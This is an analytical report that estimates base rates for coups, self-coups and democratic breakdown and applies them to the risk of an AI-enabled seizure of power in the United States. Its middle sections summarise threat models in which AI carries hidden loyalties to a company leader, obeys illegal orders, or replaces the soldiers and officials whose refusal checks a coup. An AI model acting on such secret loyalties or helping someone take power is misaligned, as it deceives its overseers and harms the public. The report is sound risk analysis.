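The worldwide rate of irregular exits can fall because more countries become democracies, which have fewer such exits, or because the risk falls within each type of regime. With two types, the world rate is:

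**World rate = (share of democracies × their rate) + (share of other states × their rate)**

The change between two periods then splits exactly into two parts:

**Effect of more democracies = change in the share of democracies × (average rate in democracies − average rate in other states)**

**Effect of changing risk = (average share of democracies × change in their rate) + (average share of other states × change in their rate)**

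"Average" here means halfway between the values for the two periods.

The table applies this to the decline after 1989. The world rates are midpoints of the earlier estimates. The later share of democracies is based on Treisman's Polity figures, 51 per cent of countries in 2000 and 57 per cent in 2010, while the earlier share is an assumption. The rates for each type also assume that democracies had a third of the risk of other states in both periods. That is close to the ratio in Goemans's estimates, which do not separate the two periods.

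| | 1945–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular exits per 100 country-years, world | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| Share of democracies | 33% | 55% |
| Assumed rate in democracies | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Assumed rate in other states | 6.3 | 3.6 |

The world rate fell by 2.6. On these assumptions, the spread of democracy accounts for 0.22 × (1.65 − 4.95), or about −0.7, which is a little over a quarter of the decline. Lower risk within each type of regime accounts for the other −1.9, of which −1.5 comes from non-democracies and −0.4 from democracies.

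The result depends little on the assumed starting share. If only a quarter of countries were democracies before 1990, the spread of democracy would explain about 37 per cent of the fall. With the shares in the table, it would explain only about half even if democracies had no irregular exits. A large part of the decline, and perhaps most of it, therefore seems to have happened within regime types. Treisman's data support this for democracies, since coups against them became much less frequent.

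Part of the decline among non-democracies may come from a change in the mix of autocracies. Military regimes made up 38 per cent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 and less than 10 per cent later, according to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*. Because military leaders lose office so often, a smaller share of them would lower the average risk even if no other autocrat became safer. Researchers could measure this effect by giving each type of autocracy its own term in the formula, but they would need irregular-exit rates for each type in both periods.

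The formula also cannot separate cause from effect, because the decline in coups may have helped democracies survive and kept new military regimes from forming.

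## Which past events resemble an AI-enabled seizure of power

The type of past event that most resembles an AI-enabled seizure of power depends on who carries it out. Coups are the closest match for a seizure by an army officer, and self-coups are the closest for one by a president. Almost no events since 1875 resemble a seizure by the head of an AI company. The rate of all irregular exits is the easiest figure to take from Archigos, but it suits none of these cases well.

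### How AI could help someone take power

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computer systems. In April 2025 they judged that existing AI was too limited to help much with a coup. They expect any attempt to come from a head of state, a military official or the leader of a project building the most advanced AI. They make no claim about how many such people would want to try.

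One route to a seizure of power is AI that openly obeys an institution's leader. Suppose an army under pressure from a rival power buys robots to replace its soldiers. The manufacturer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority. If the head of state later gives an illegal order, the robots might carry it out.

AI could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve its owner while working for someone else, as a spy would. The head of an AI company could have its AI build such a loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to later ones until some reached the army. A secretly loyal system would work flexibly for its controller in any situation, unlike a system with a backdoor, which misbehaves when it receives a particular input. Researchers had already trained AI to deceive users about its intentions by 2025, but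 Davidson and colleagues describe that deception as basic and easy to discover.

The remaining route is exclusive access, where a few people keep the most capable AI for themselves. They might use it to hack an army's robots, or to design and build weapons in secret. Raising a private army today takes many people and a long time, so a government would notice, but it might not notice if an automated factory that normally makes delivery drones started making weapons.

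These routes can combine. For example, someone with sole access to the best AI for research could use it to hide loyalties that outside auditors using weaker AI would miss.

Some of the scenarios don't require robot soldiers. In one, officers hack an AI system that advises the whole army and use it to tell every commander that the coup already has broad support. In another, a president uses AI to win elections, prosecute opponents and stage a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power. He then declares an emergency and eventually dissolves the legislature. The scenarios help identify similar past events, but because they are invented, they are not evidence of how likely a takeover is.

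### Whether AI removes the need for supporters

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. In 1973, the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left office rather than carry out Richard Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The next official in line carried it out, so a few refusals are not always enough to stop an order. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this check, because machines could do the work of people who might refuse. After a takeover, strikes would no longer put pressure on the new ruler if AI could do the strikers' jobs, and he could even replace the allies who had helped him.

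By one estimate, the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion AI workers by 2030, each equivalent to one person. This comes from dividing a forecast of the company's computing power, 10²³ operations per second, by estimates of what a human brain uses, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The calculation assumes that AI will need no more computing power than a brain to do the same work. It covers only mental work, and holding a capital city would also take robots or drones.

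Some past coups needed very few people. Davidson and colleagues cite coups by 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and 10 in Ghana in 1981. They date the Gabonese coup to 1963 and call it a success, but it took place in February 1964. French troops restored the president within days, so it would count as a failure under Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule. The other two cases still show that a small group of soldiers can overthrow a government if the rest of the army does not intervene.

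This means that someone could stage a coup without automating the whole army. But it also suggests that the main obstacle was often stopping everyone else from intervening, rather than finding enough participants. AI would help prevent intervention only if it could disable other units, mislead them or convince them that they had already lost.

There are other reasons to doubt that AI would end the need for supporters. People would still have to approve, buy and install the AI that later replaced them. In the scenario where a president fills the government with obedient AI, officials resign in protest, and the plan can proceed only if the courts allow it. Military AI could even make coups harder if its makers trained it to refuse illegal orders and no single person commanded much of it. Davidson and colleagues recommend both measures. The effect on coups therefore depends on how capable the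 AI is, who controls it and what rules it follows.

All past coup rates come from a time when plotters needed other people's help. If that need kept coups rare, the risk will exceed past rates once AI can do those people's work. The size of the gap will vary by country and by reference class.

### Why all irregular exits is the wrong class

Assassins killed three US presidents after 1875: James Garfield in 1881, William McKinley in 1901 and John F. Kennedy in 1963. Archigos's rule on assassinations implies that it codes all three deaths as irregular exits. If so, the United States had three irregular exits in the 141 years from 1875 to 2015, or about 2 per 100 years.

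A forecaster who took that as the rate of seizures of power would put the chance of one at about 1 in 50 each year. Yet none of the three killings was a seizure of power. The vice-president took over each time, as the constitution prescribed, so there were three irregular exits but no irregular transitions. (One country's record is too short to show that the risk is zero. With a true rate of 2 irregular transitions per 100 years, there would still be about a 6 per cent chance of seeing none in 141 years.)

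The world rate has the same problem. Rebels, crowds and lone assassins caused about a quarter of irregular exits between 1919 and 2004, and they were very different from the officers, presidents and executives Davidson and colleagues consider. Some revolutions, such as Iran's, succeeded because huge numbers of people took part, which is the opposite of a takeover by a small group.

The rate of irregular exits is not an upper limit on the rate of seizures of power, even though it includes so many kinds of events, because it leaves out every leader who illegally stays in power.

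### Irregular transitions

Irregular transitions are a better match for an AI-enabled seizure of power because they exclude cases where the next leader takes over by the rules, as happened after all three assassinations of US presidents since 1875. Goemans and colleagues found 245 irregular transitions, which gives a rate of 2.1 per 100 country-years, with a 95 per cent interval of about 1.8 to 2.3.

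The class still includes revolutions and rebel victories, as well as cases where one general replaced another and the regime continued. The rate is also a 130-year average, and irregular exits became much rarer after 1989. If irregular transitions declined by the same proportion, their rate from 2001 to 2013 was about 0.8 per 100 country-years.

By Polity scores, only 6 of the 245 country-years also contained a move from democracy to autocracy. Those 6 are not necessarily a count of the times someone seized power from a democracy. Treating them as one would give a rate of 0.05 per 100 country-years.

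That would almost certainly be too low. Goemans and colleagues found 74 moves to autocracy, and Treisman attributes 44 per cent of the democratic breakdowns in the Polity data to coups. At that rate, about 33 of the 74 would be coups. The two studies cover different years and set slightly different thresholds for democracy, but this seems unlikely to explain a gap between 6 and 33. Matching by year may miss some coups because the resulting change in Polity score falls in a different calendar year.

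### Coups by officers and officials

Powell and Thyne's list contains about two successful coups per 100 country-years since 1950. These coups closely resemble a seizure of power by officers who use AI to command or hack an army's robots, because in both cases a small group inside the state tries to take power before anyone else can respond. The resemblance is even closer for an ordinary coup in which AI only helps with planning or deception.

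Past coups happened mostly in poorer countries and in regimes between democracy and autocracy, while Davidson and colleagues name the United States as the country at the frontier of AI development and China as a possible future leader. The worldwide coup rate is therefore more relevant to a coup-prone country that buys AI-controlled weapons than to the United States. It is also a poor guide to China, where one party controls the army.

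About half of all coup attempts since 1950 succeeded. If AI made every attempt succeed but the number of attempts stayed the same, the rate of successful coups would only roughly double. Any larger increase would require more attempts.

Davidson and colleagues think that many people in powerful positions might attempt a takeover only if an easy opportunity came their way, and exclusive access to powerful AI could create such opportunities. Lists of coups contain little evidence on this because they include people who tried, but not those who would have tried if it had been easier.

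### Foreign invasions and rebel victories

In one respect, a takeover by a private robot army would be more like a foreign-imposed exit than a coup. Coup plotters depend on members of their own country's forces, while an invader, like the owner of a robot army, has a separate army.

Invasion is also the main way rich, established democracies have fallen. Treisman lists Norway, Denmark, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and France among the democracies that ended through invasion around the start of the Second World War. Germany did not need the cooperation of their officers and officials to win, so the loyalty of those people could not save them. Rich democracies may have so few coups largely because their officers refuse to join one. If so, their record is much weaker evidence that they would withstand an attacker who doesn't need officers.

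The comparison is limited because Germany was a large state that had spent years rearming, and its neighbours knew it. A company or group of officials would have to build a comparable force without the government stopping them, and nobody has yet done that in a rich democracy.

Foreign-imposed exits are a more direct comparison when the attacker is another government. Davidson and colleagues mention that a foreign adversary could plant hidden loyalties in another country's AI. They also suggest that whoever seized power in the country leading in AI could go on to dominate the rest of the world.

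If a foreign government took control of a country's military robots and used them to remove the country's leader, the exit might be hard to classify. The forces would be domestic, as in a foreign-backed coup, but nobody in the country would have taken part. Calling it a foreign-imposed exit would be reasonable, but the Archigos rule was not written for such a case.

Rebel victories also involve a force independent of the state's army. Rebels removed about 0.5 leaders per 100 country-years between 1919 and 2004. But most rebel movements recruit large numbers of people and fight in the open for years. A secretly built robot army would do neither, so this rate is a weak guide to how often one would remove a leader.

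### Leaders who illegally stay in office

A head of state who controls obedient AI could stay in office by cancelling the next election, without having to overthrow anyone. As explained earlier, neither Archigos nor Powell and Thyne's list would record this.

Zhu has compiled a separate list of these self-coups, defined as cases where a leader uses unconstitutional means to stay in office beyond the term the constitution allows. It contains 83 attempts between 1945 and 2023, of which 64 succeeded. The state counts used for the earlier estimates give about 11,400 country-years in that period, so there were about 0.7 attempts and 0.6 successes per 100 country-years, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.4 to 0.7 for successes.

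Self-coups succeeded 77 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for coups, probably because a sitting leader already commands the army and the civil service. AI therefore has less room to raise the success rate of self-coups, so its main effect might again be on how many leaders attempt one.

The risk is higher than 0.6 per 100 country-years for leaders who face a term limit, because that figure also covers many rulers who have no fixed term, including absolute monarchs and prime ministers who can serve for as long as they keep winning elections. If, for example, half of the country-years had a limit on the leader's time in office, the rate among those would be 1.1 per 100. Zhu finds that self-coups are most likely in presidential democracies and in personalist regimes, where one person already holds much of the power.

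This definition also excludes leaders who remove the checks on their power but do not overstay their terms, which Zhu treats as a different process called executive aggrandisement. A president who used AI to weaken the courts and prosecute opponents might not appear on the list until his term should have ended, when the seizure could already be complete.

The line between the two is not always clear. Zhu's example of a self-coup is Peru in 1992, when President Alberto Fujimori, with three years left in his term, dissolved Congress, suspended the constitution and ruled by decree. He stayed in office until 2000, so a forecaster who looked only at exits would miss the 1992 self-coup.

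Treisman classified how each democracy ended, using three measures of democracy. His classification gives another way to estimate how much the exit data leave out, though only for democracies.

| Measure of democracy | Ended by a coup | Ended by the sitting leader | Ended by invasion or civil war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polity, since the early 1800s | 44% | 49% | 8% |
| Lexical Index, since the early 1800s | 51% | 39% | 10% |
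| Freedom House, since 1972 | 23% | 76% | 1% |

Percentages may not add up to 100 because of rounding. A forecaster who counted only removals from office would miss between two-fifths and three-quarters of these breakdowns. The share caused by sitting leaders is highest in the Freedom House data, partly because that series starts in 1972 and coups became rarer soon afterwards. Treisman finds that sitting leaders now end democracies more often than coups do, mainly because coups declined, not because takeovers by sitting leaders became unusually common.

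Self-coups are the closest precedent for a head of state using AI to stay in power. The main difference is that past leaders needed judges, election officials and soldiers to cooperate, and some attempts failed because these people refused.

### Democratic breakdown in rich countries

For the United States and similar countries, a forecaster could use the rate at which rich, long-established democracies break down by any means, including coups and takeovers by sitting leaders. An earlier version of *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman 2023) estimated this rate at 1 in 2,500 per year for a country like the United States. The published version again calls the probability of a US breakdown "extremely low".

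Stanford University's *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, a summary of his analysis, adds that a gradual erosion in the quality of US democracy is still quite plausible. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise*, a 2026 essay in the Journal of Democracy, is more pessimistic, arguing that theories better grounded in history would have highlighted the risk of backsliding in Western democracies, particularly the United States.

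Both could be right, because a democracy can deteriorate a great deal before it crosses the threshold for breakdown. Treisman's estimate therefore offers some reassurance about a sudden coup, but less about a president who uses AI to weaken institutions one at a time, because the early stages might not count as a breakdown.

The class fits well because it covers the right kind of country and counts the end of democracy whoever causes it. Its weakness is that a takeover without human supporters would be a new mechanism, and Treisman notes that forecasts from past data hold only "if current trends and mechanisms persist".

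The reason rich democracies have been so stable affects how well their low rate of power seizures predicts the risk in a world with advanced AI. If people in these countries seldom want to seize power, perhaps because they can live well without it, the low rate should partly carry over. If soldiers and officials refuse to help anyone who tries, AI could remove that protection. In Treisman's models, income and long experience of democracy are associated with democratic survival, but the models don't establish which explanation is right.

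### Takeovers by companies

A seizure of power by the head of an AI project is the hardest kind to match with past events. If a company's chief executive overthrew a government, it would be a coup under Powell and Thyne's definition only if officers or officials led it with him, or if the company had become part of the state. Archigos would record an irregular exit, but no data set discussed so far has a category for companies.

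A secret takeover might leave no record. Archigos lists rulers who govern from behind the scenes, such as Trujillo, but only when its compilers know about them. An executive whose AI secretly controlled a president's decisions would succeed only as long as nobody knew.

A few cases come close to a corporate takeover. In December 1895, the administrator of Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company led several hundred armed men, many of them company police, into the Transvaal to help overthrow its government. The planned uprising largely failed, and his men surrendered within days. In Hawaii in 1893, a group of businessmen and lawyers overthrew Queen Liliuokalani while US marines were ashore, and set up their own government. In 1911, the banana merchant Samuel Zemurray financed an invasion of Honduras by a former president, Manuel Bonilla, who returned to office the following year.

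None of these is a clear case of a company's leader seizing a state. Rhodes's company failed, the group in Hawaii was not a company, and Zemurray helped someone else into power. All three targets were also small states. The clearest example of company rule is the East India Company, which governed much of India with its own army until the British government took over in 1858.

Hardly any company since 1875 has had enough force to challenge a major state, so most of the 12,600 leader-years in this period do not belong in the denominator when estimating the risk that a company seizes power. Zero successes across all those years therefore does not show that the risk is close to zero. Nor is the lack of precedents good evidence of what company leaders would do if AI gave them that force.

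### Rates for each reference class

The table gives the available rates. Because the classes overlap, adding the rates together would count some events more than once.

| Reference class | Rate per 100 country-years | Years | What it can inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| All irregular exits | 4.6 | 1875–2004 | None of the routes directly, because it includes assassinations and protests and omits self-coups |
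| Irregular transitions | 2.1 | 1875–2004 | Any takeover that openly replaces the leader in breach of the rules |
| Successful coups by officers or officials | About 2 | Since 1950 | Officers or officials who control obedient military AI, hack it or use AI to plan a coup |
| Rebel victories | 0.5 | 1919–2004 | A secretly built private army, but only weakly |
| Foreign-imposed exits | 0.6 (about 0.1 since 1990) | 1875–2004 | A foreign government that hacks another state's AI or plants hidden loyalties in it |
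| Successful self-coups | 0.6 | 1945–2023 | A head of state who uses obedient AI, or exclusive access to it, to stay in power |
| Breakdown of a rich, long-established democracy | 0.04 (from almost 0 to 0.6, depending on the measure) | Early 1800s–2018 | A takeover by officers or a sitting leader in a country like the United States |
| Seizure of a state by a company's leaders | No usable rate | 1875–2026 | Heads of AI companies who use hidden loyalties or exclusive access |

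## Turning a base rate into a forecast and testing it

Judging by the historical record, the United States has about a 1 per cent chance of a seizure of power over ten years, before any allowance for AI. Other reference classes give estimates from 0.4 to more than 20 per cent. The allowance for AI is mostly a matter of judgement, and the track record of existing forecasting models is little help in checking it.

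### Specifying the question

One question to forecast is whether any person or group will illegally take or keep control of the US federal government between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2036. The United States is a natural example because it hosts leading AI developers.

The forecaster has to decide in advance how to treat difficult cases. Powell and Thyne's threshold requires control to last at least seven days, so failed attempts don't count. A president who cancels an election or shuts down Congress counts, but an assassination followed by a lawful succession doesn't. A president who slowly weakens the courts is harder to classify, so the question needs a clear line, such as staying in office after the term ends without winning a valid election.

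The question covers seizures with and without AI. The historical rates come from a world without advanced AI, so it is easiest to estimate the ordinary risk first and then add the risk from AI.

A forecasting question about China would need a different event. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that China and Russia are at very large risk of a takeover by their own leaders. He adds that in China this might only cement the existing system, so forecasters could disagree about whether anyone had seized power.

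### Converting a yearly risk into a ten-year risk

If the chance of a seizure in any one year is p, the chance of getting through the year without one is 1 − p. The chance of getting through n years is that number multiplied by itself n times. Therefore:

**Probability of at least one event in n years = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If the risk is 2 per cent a year, the chance of ten years without an event is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent, so the ten-year risk is about 18 per cent. Multiplying 2 per cent by ten gives 20 per cent, which is slightly too high because it counts a decade with two events twice. The error grows over longer periods, and over 60 years multiplication gives an impossible 120 per cent, while the formula gives 70 per cent.

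If the risk changes over time, the forecaster multiplies together the chances of getting through each year. Beger and colleagues use this method to combine six monthly forecasts into one for the full six months.

### Why a world average fails for a stable country

Suppose that 80 of 100 countries are stable, with a yearly risk of 0.05 per cent, and the other 20 are unstable, with a yearly risk of 9.8 per cent. The average yearly risk is 2 per cent, which converts to 18 per cent over ten years. But the ten-year risk is 0.5 per cent in each stable country and 64 per cent in each unstable one.

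The 18 per cent is also too high as an average across all 100 countries. The correct ten-year average is 13 per cent, because some unstable countries have several events in the same decade and others have none.

More detailed models can make a similar mistake. Ward and Beger (2017), in *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, estimated the risk of a coup attempt in 161 countries and gave the United States about 2 per cent for the year. They explain that its infant mortality is higher than in other developed countries. Infant mortality may help to separate poor, coup-prone countries from richer ones, but a slightly higher rate doesn't necessarily make a rich democracy prone to coups.

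A 2 per cent annual risk would be hard to reconcile with the record of similar countries. The roughly 20 rich, long-established democracies described earlier have about 1,500 country-years since 1950, so at that rate they would have had about 30 coup attempts. They had very few, including the French generals' revolt in Algiers in 1961.

### Estimating a risk when nothing has happened

None of those democracies had a clear successful coup, but that doesn't mean the risk is zero. Two simple methods give a more useful estimate.

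The first finds the highest risk that is still reasonably consistent with the record. If the yearly risk is p, the chance of seeing no events in n country-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives:

**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3 ÷ n**

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 1,000 event-free country-years, the upper bound is about 0.3 per cent a year. If the true risk were higher, the chance of seeing no events would be less than 5 per cent.

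The second method, which comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives a single estimate. It starts by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n years with no event, each value receives a weight proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, so high risks count for very little. The weighted average is:

**∫p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 ÷ (n + 2)**

With 1,000 event-free country-years, this gives about 0.1 per cent a year. The estimate depends on the starting assumption, which treats a yearly risk of 90 per cent as being as plausible as one of 0.1 per cent. A common alternative, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, puts more initial weight on risks near 0 or 100 per cent and gives about 0.05 per cent.

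The rich democracies had no events in 1,500 country-years, which gives an upper bound of 0.2 per cent a year and a Laplace estimate of 0.07 per cent. Both are probably somewhat low, because the group excludes any country that lost its democracy to a lasting dictatorship.

Neither method can estimate the risk from advanced AI, because past country-years without such AI cannot show how dangerous it is, however many there are. If one country had gone five years with AI capable of supporting a coup and no one had seized power, the exact upper bound would be 45 per cent a year and Laplace's estimate would be 14 per cent. Both figures would reflect how little data five years provides.

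### How the answer depends on the reference class

The table converts several yearly rates into ten-year probabilities. The two Laplace rows assume no event in the period.

| Reference class | Yearly risk | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| Successful coups and self-coups worldwide since the mid-twentieth century | 2.6% | 23% |
| Irregular transitions worldwide, 1875–2004 | 2.1% | 19% |
| Successful coups worldwide, March 2001 to December 2013 | 0.7% | 7% |
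| The United States alone, 1875–2025 (Laplace) | 0.65% | 6% |
| Rich, long-established democracies since 1950 (Laplace) | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| Treisman's model for a country like the United States | 0.04% | 0.4% |

The US record alone gives a higher estimate than the record of all rich democracies because 151 years is a small sample. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the US rate is 2 per cent a year, close to the world average. A forecaster can conclude that the United States is much safer than the average country only by assuming that it resembles other rich democracies.

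That assumption seems reasonable, so the last two rows are the best starting point. An estimate of about 1 per cent over ten years allows for the ways they may be too low. Treisman's highest estimate, which uses a different measure of democracy, converts to 6 per cent over ten years, so a range that stops at 1 or 2 per cent would be too narrow.

### How much AI should raise the estimate

If a seizure of power no longer needs many human supporters, the risk should rise. How much it rises depends on how soon AI can do the supporters' work in places that matter, how likely someone who controls that AI is to attempt a takeover, and how likely the attempt is to succeed. The values used for these inputs are invented to show how disagreement about each one affects the forecast.

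| | Slow adoption, strong safeguards | Middle case | Fast adoption, weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiently capable AI is in use in time | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Someone with control of it attempts a seizure | 5% | 15% | 40% |
| The attempt succeeds | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Ten-year risk added by AI | 0.3% | 2% | 13% |
| Total, with an ordinary risk of 1% | 1.3% | 3% | 14% |

None of the individual inputs is absurd, yet the added risk in the last column is more than 40 times that in the first.

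Slow military adoption lowers the first input. Davidson says on AXRP that he does not expect one general-purpose AI to control all the robots and drones. He thinks it might be impossible for a company's AI to keep hidden control over hundreds of specialised systems while military contractors check the designs and security staff look for foreign interference. But slow adoption may only postpone the risk, so it should lower a ten-year forecast more than a thirty-year one.

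Less advanced AI might also be enough for a coup. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson suggests that existing drones could support one, although the army might then take back control. He thinks such a plan would probably need something else to hold the army back, such as a president who supported the coup, in which case human resistance would still matter.

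Institutional resistance lowers the second and third inputs. Davidson describes US military personnel as strongly opposed to breaking the law and confident that their colleagues are too. These attitudes protect the country as long as people rather than AI hold key posts. They could also protect it later if personnel insist on safeguards before handing their work to AI.

The value of defensive AI depends on what it does in a crisis. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to expect that it will. Few soldiers want to fight their own side, so they join whoever seems likely to win. Davidson infers that a coup could succeed with only a tenth of an automated army secretly loyal to the plotters, if the rest were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. A rule against joining a coup would therefore be weaker than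 a rule to help stop one, though the second rule would be dangerous if the AI misjudged who was acting illegally.

Ward and Beger suggest that the internet may have made coups easier to organise but also easier to suppress. They offer this as a possible reason why coups became rarer, but don't test it. During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, President Erdoğan appeared on television through a video call and urged citizens to resist. AI could similarly help both plotters and governments, and which side gained more would depend on who had the better systems.

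### Davidson's estimate of 10 per cent

In the Future of Life Institute interview *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, dated 17 July 2025, the host asked about the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years. Davidson replied, "I would guess it's 10% or something," and specified that he meant the United States. Based on existing political trends and ignoring AI, he would put the risk at "maybe around 2%".

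If the risk were constant, 10 per cent over 30 years would mean about 0.35 per cent a year, or 3.5 per cent over ten years. Davidson's figure without AI would mean 0.07 per cent a year, which matches the Laplace estimate for rich democracies. The match doesn't confirm either number, because both are rough and his is a guess.

The difference implies that AI makes a US coup about five times as likely. As explained earlier, a higher success rate could at most roughly double the risk, so the rest of the increase would have to come from more attempts.

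Davidson's argument is inconsistent with a constant yearly risk. He expects the danger to emerge and be resolved within about four years, perhaps with no election during that time. Afterwards, AI systems that preserve the balance of power could make democracies much safer than they are now. If the whole 10 per cent risk fell within those four years, the yearly risk would be about 2.6 per cent during them and close to zero before and after.

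A ten-year forecast then depends mainly on when the dangerous period comes. The forecast is 5 per cent if half of the 10 per cent thirty-year risk falls in the first decade, and almost 10 per cent if nearly all of it does. Davidson did not give a five-year figure, but he said he could not rule out AI taking over AI research within three years and someone using it to seize power two years later.

On the AXRP podcast, he gives the same 10 per cent for the United States, without a time period, and calls the number "very made up". He thinks some conditions are fairly likely, including that only a few companies will develop superintelligent AI. He thinks others are less likely, such as an executive deciding to do something as extreme as building in a secret loyalty, and the plan then working. He suggests 40 per cent for each of two steps, which gives 16 per cent, so reaching 10 per cent requires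 further doubts. He then says the total should perhaps be higher, because a company and a president offer separate routes to a coup.

An estimate built from a chain of steps like this can also be too low if the forecaster treats the steps as unrelated. If an executive has built in a secret loyalty, the company's checks have probably already failed, which makes the next step more likely. The forecaster should therefore estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened.

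Thirty years without a coup would do little to help a forecaster choose between a thirty-year risk of 2 per cent and one of 10 per cent. The chance of seeing no coup in that time is 98 per cent under the lower estimate and 90 per cent under the higher one. A forecaster who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely to be right should therefore still give the higher one a 48 per cent chance after thirty years without a coup.

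Watching for changes in the inputs is therefore more practical. Davidson suggests tracking how far the leading AI companies are ahead of their rivals, how much government and military work AI does, and whether the AI doing that work has safeguards against illegal orders. He would also track how much Congress, the courts and the public know about the use of dangerous capabilities. Forecasters could predict each of these over a year or two and check whether they were right.

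### The 2014 forecasts of irregular leadership change

Beger and colleagues tried to forecast which countries would have an irregular leadership change between April and September 2014. They worked for the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research programme, and used the 45 changes described earlier. Their data had one observation per country per month, and about 0.17 per cent of these observations contained such a change.

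The forecasts come from a split-population duration model, which separates stable countries from unstable ones. One part estimates the probability that a country is at risk at all, using slow-changing features such as income. The other estimates the probability of a change in a given month if the country is at risk, using the time since the last change and signs of trouble such as protests. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the forecast. If a country has a 5 per cent chance of being at risk, and at-risk countries face a 1 per cent monthly risk, its forecast for the month is 0.05 per cent.

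This avoids applying a world average to Canada or Japan, but it can miss a new kind of danger. The model learns from past periods of stability that ended in an irregular change and treats periods that had not ended that way as immune, so a country with no history of coups could look safe until its first one. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that later events could prove some of these classifications wrong.

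They built seven models, each on a different theme, such as protest, internal conflict or financial trouble. They fitted the models to data up to December 2009 and used the next 28 months to set each model's weight. The model of unrest spreading from neighbouring countries received 68 per cent of the weight, and the internal conflict model received 29 per cent. The final test used data from May 2012 to March 2014.

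In that test, the combined model had an AUC of 0.839, which is the chance that it gave a higher forecast to a randomly chosen month with an irregular change than to a randomly chosen month without one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Only eight monthly observations in the test contained an irregular change, so one or two different outcomes could have changed the score noticeably.

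The model also classified 99.2 per cent of the observations correctly, but predicting "no change" every time would have been right in 99.8 per cent of cases. At the cut-off that Beger and colleagues preferred, the model predicted about a quarter of the irregular changes, and about half of its warnings came within six months of such a change.

A revised version of the paper ranks Ukraine highest for mid-2014, at 28 per cent, followed by Bosnia and Herzegovina at 19, Yemen at 10, Egypt at 7 and Thailand at 6. The original forecast ranked Thailand fourth, at 9 per cent. The Thai army took power on 22 May 2014.

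The researchers announced their success that day in *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014), a post on their blog, Predictive Heuristics. They included their top 20 forecasts but could not yet share the full report. They had delivered it on 8 May, a day after a court removed Thailand's prime minister, but it used data only up to March. A reader pointed out that the model had given a 91 per cent chance of no irregular change in Thailand. Beger replied that 9 per cent was 50 times the base rate, but he was comparing a six-month forecast with a monthly rate. The six-month base rate is about 1 per cent, so the forecast was about nine times as high.

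The other four countries at the top do not seem to have had an irregular change in the period. Ukraine and Egypt elected new presidents, and Bosnia's prime minister stayed in office. In Yemen, rebels captured the capital in September and the prime minister resigned, but President Hadi remained in office until the following January.

The revised probabilities for the 20 highest-ranked countries add up to 1.2 expected changes, so one clear case, Thailand, is about what the model implied. If the countries were independent, the chance of at least one change was 72 per cent. Thailand is therefore modest evidence that the ranking was useful, but one case cannot show whether the probabilities were accurate.

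The next published forecast, for January to June 2015, did worse. It ranked Burkina Faso first, at 5.8 per cent, but the country's president had already lost office the previous October. That was a month after the 2014 forecast period ended, and the 2014 forecast had not placed Burkina Faso in its top 20. Yemen, where Hadi resigned in January 2015 and later fled the country, ranked only 33rd.

*When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (Predictive Heuristics, 2015) examines why Yemen fell from third place in the 2014 forecast. The researchers could restore its high ranking only by taking three steps together: dropping data from the 1990s, going back to the 2014 models and using doubtful estimates of how many Yemenis belonged to groups excluded from power. Yemen's high ranking in 2014 therefore depended partly on doubtful data.

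### Later coup forecasts

Ward and Beger's 2017 coup forecasts ranked Burundi first, with a 12 per cent chance of an attempt. The forecasts added up to about five attempts worldwide. Ward and Beger warned that this total was probably too high, because the models were trained on data from decades when coups were more common.

Their later forecasts for 2020 used random forests, which combine many decision trees. Predictive Heuristics' *How are coups measured?* gives scores from test forecasts for 2010 to 2019. The last column shows how well a model avoids false alarms while finding real cases. A model with no skill would score about the same as the share in the third column.

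| Outcome | Country-years with an event | Share of all country-years | AUC | Precision-recall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any coup attempt | 18 | 1.2% | 0.810 | 0.047 |
| Successful coup | 10 | 0.7% | 0.781 | 0.043 |
| Failed attempt | 9 | 0.6% | 0.800 | 0.021 |

The models' precision-recall scores were three to six times what guessing would achieve. But a score of 0.047 means that, of the country-years ranked at least as high as one with a real coup attempt, on average fewer than one in 20 had an attempt. Such a model can help an analyst decide which countries to watch, but most of its warnings will be false alarms.

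CoupCast, which Curtis Bell developed at the One Earth Future foundation, gave a 69 per cent chance of a coup attempt somewhere in Africa in 2018, but none occurred. For 2019, it gave 55.5 per cent, according to The Conversation's *No coups occurred in 2018. Will next year be so stable?* (2018). Sudan's army overthrew Bashir in April 2019.

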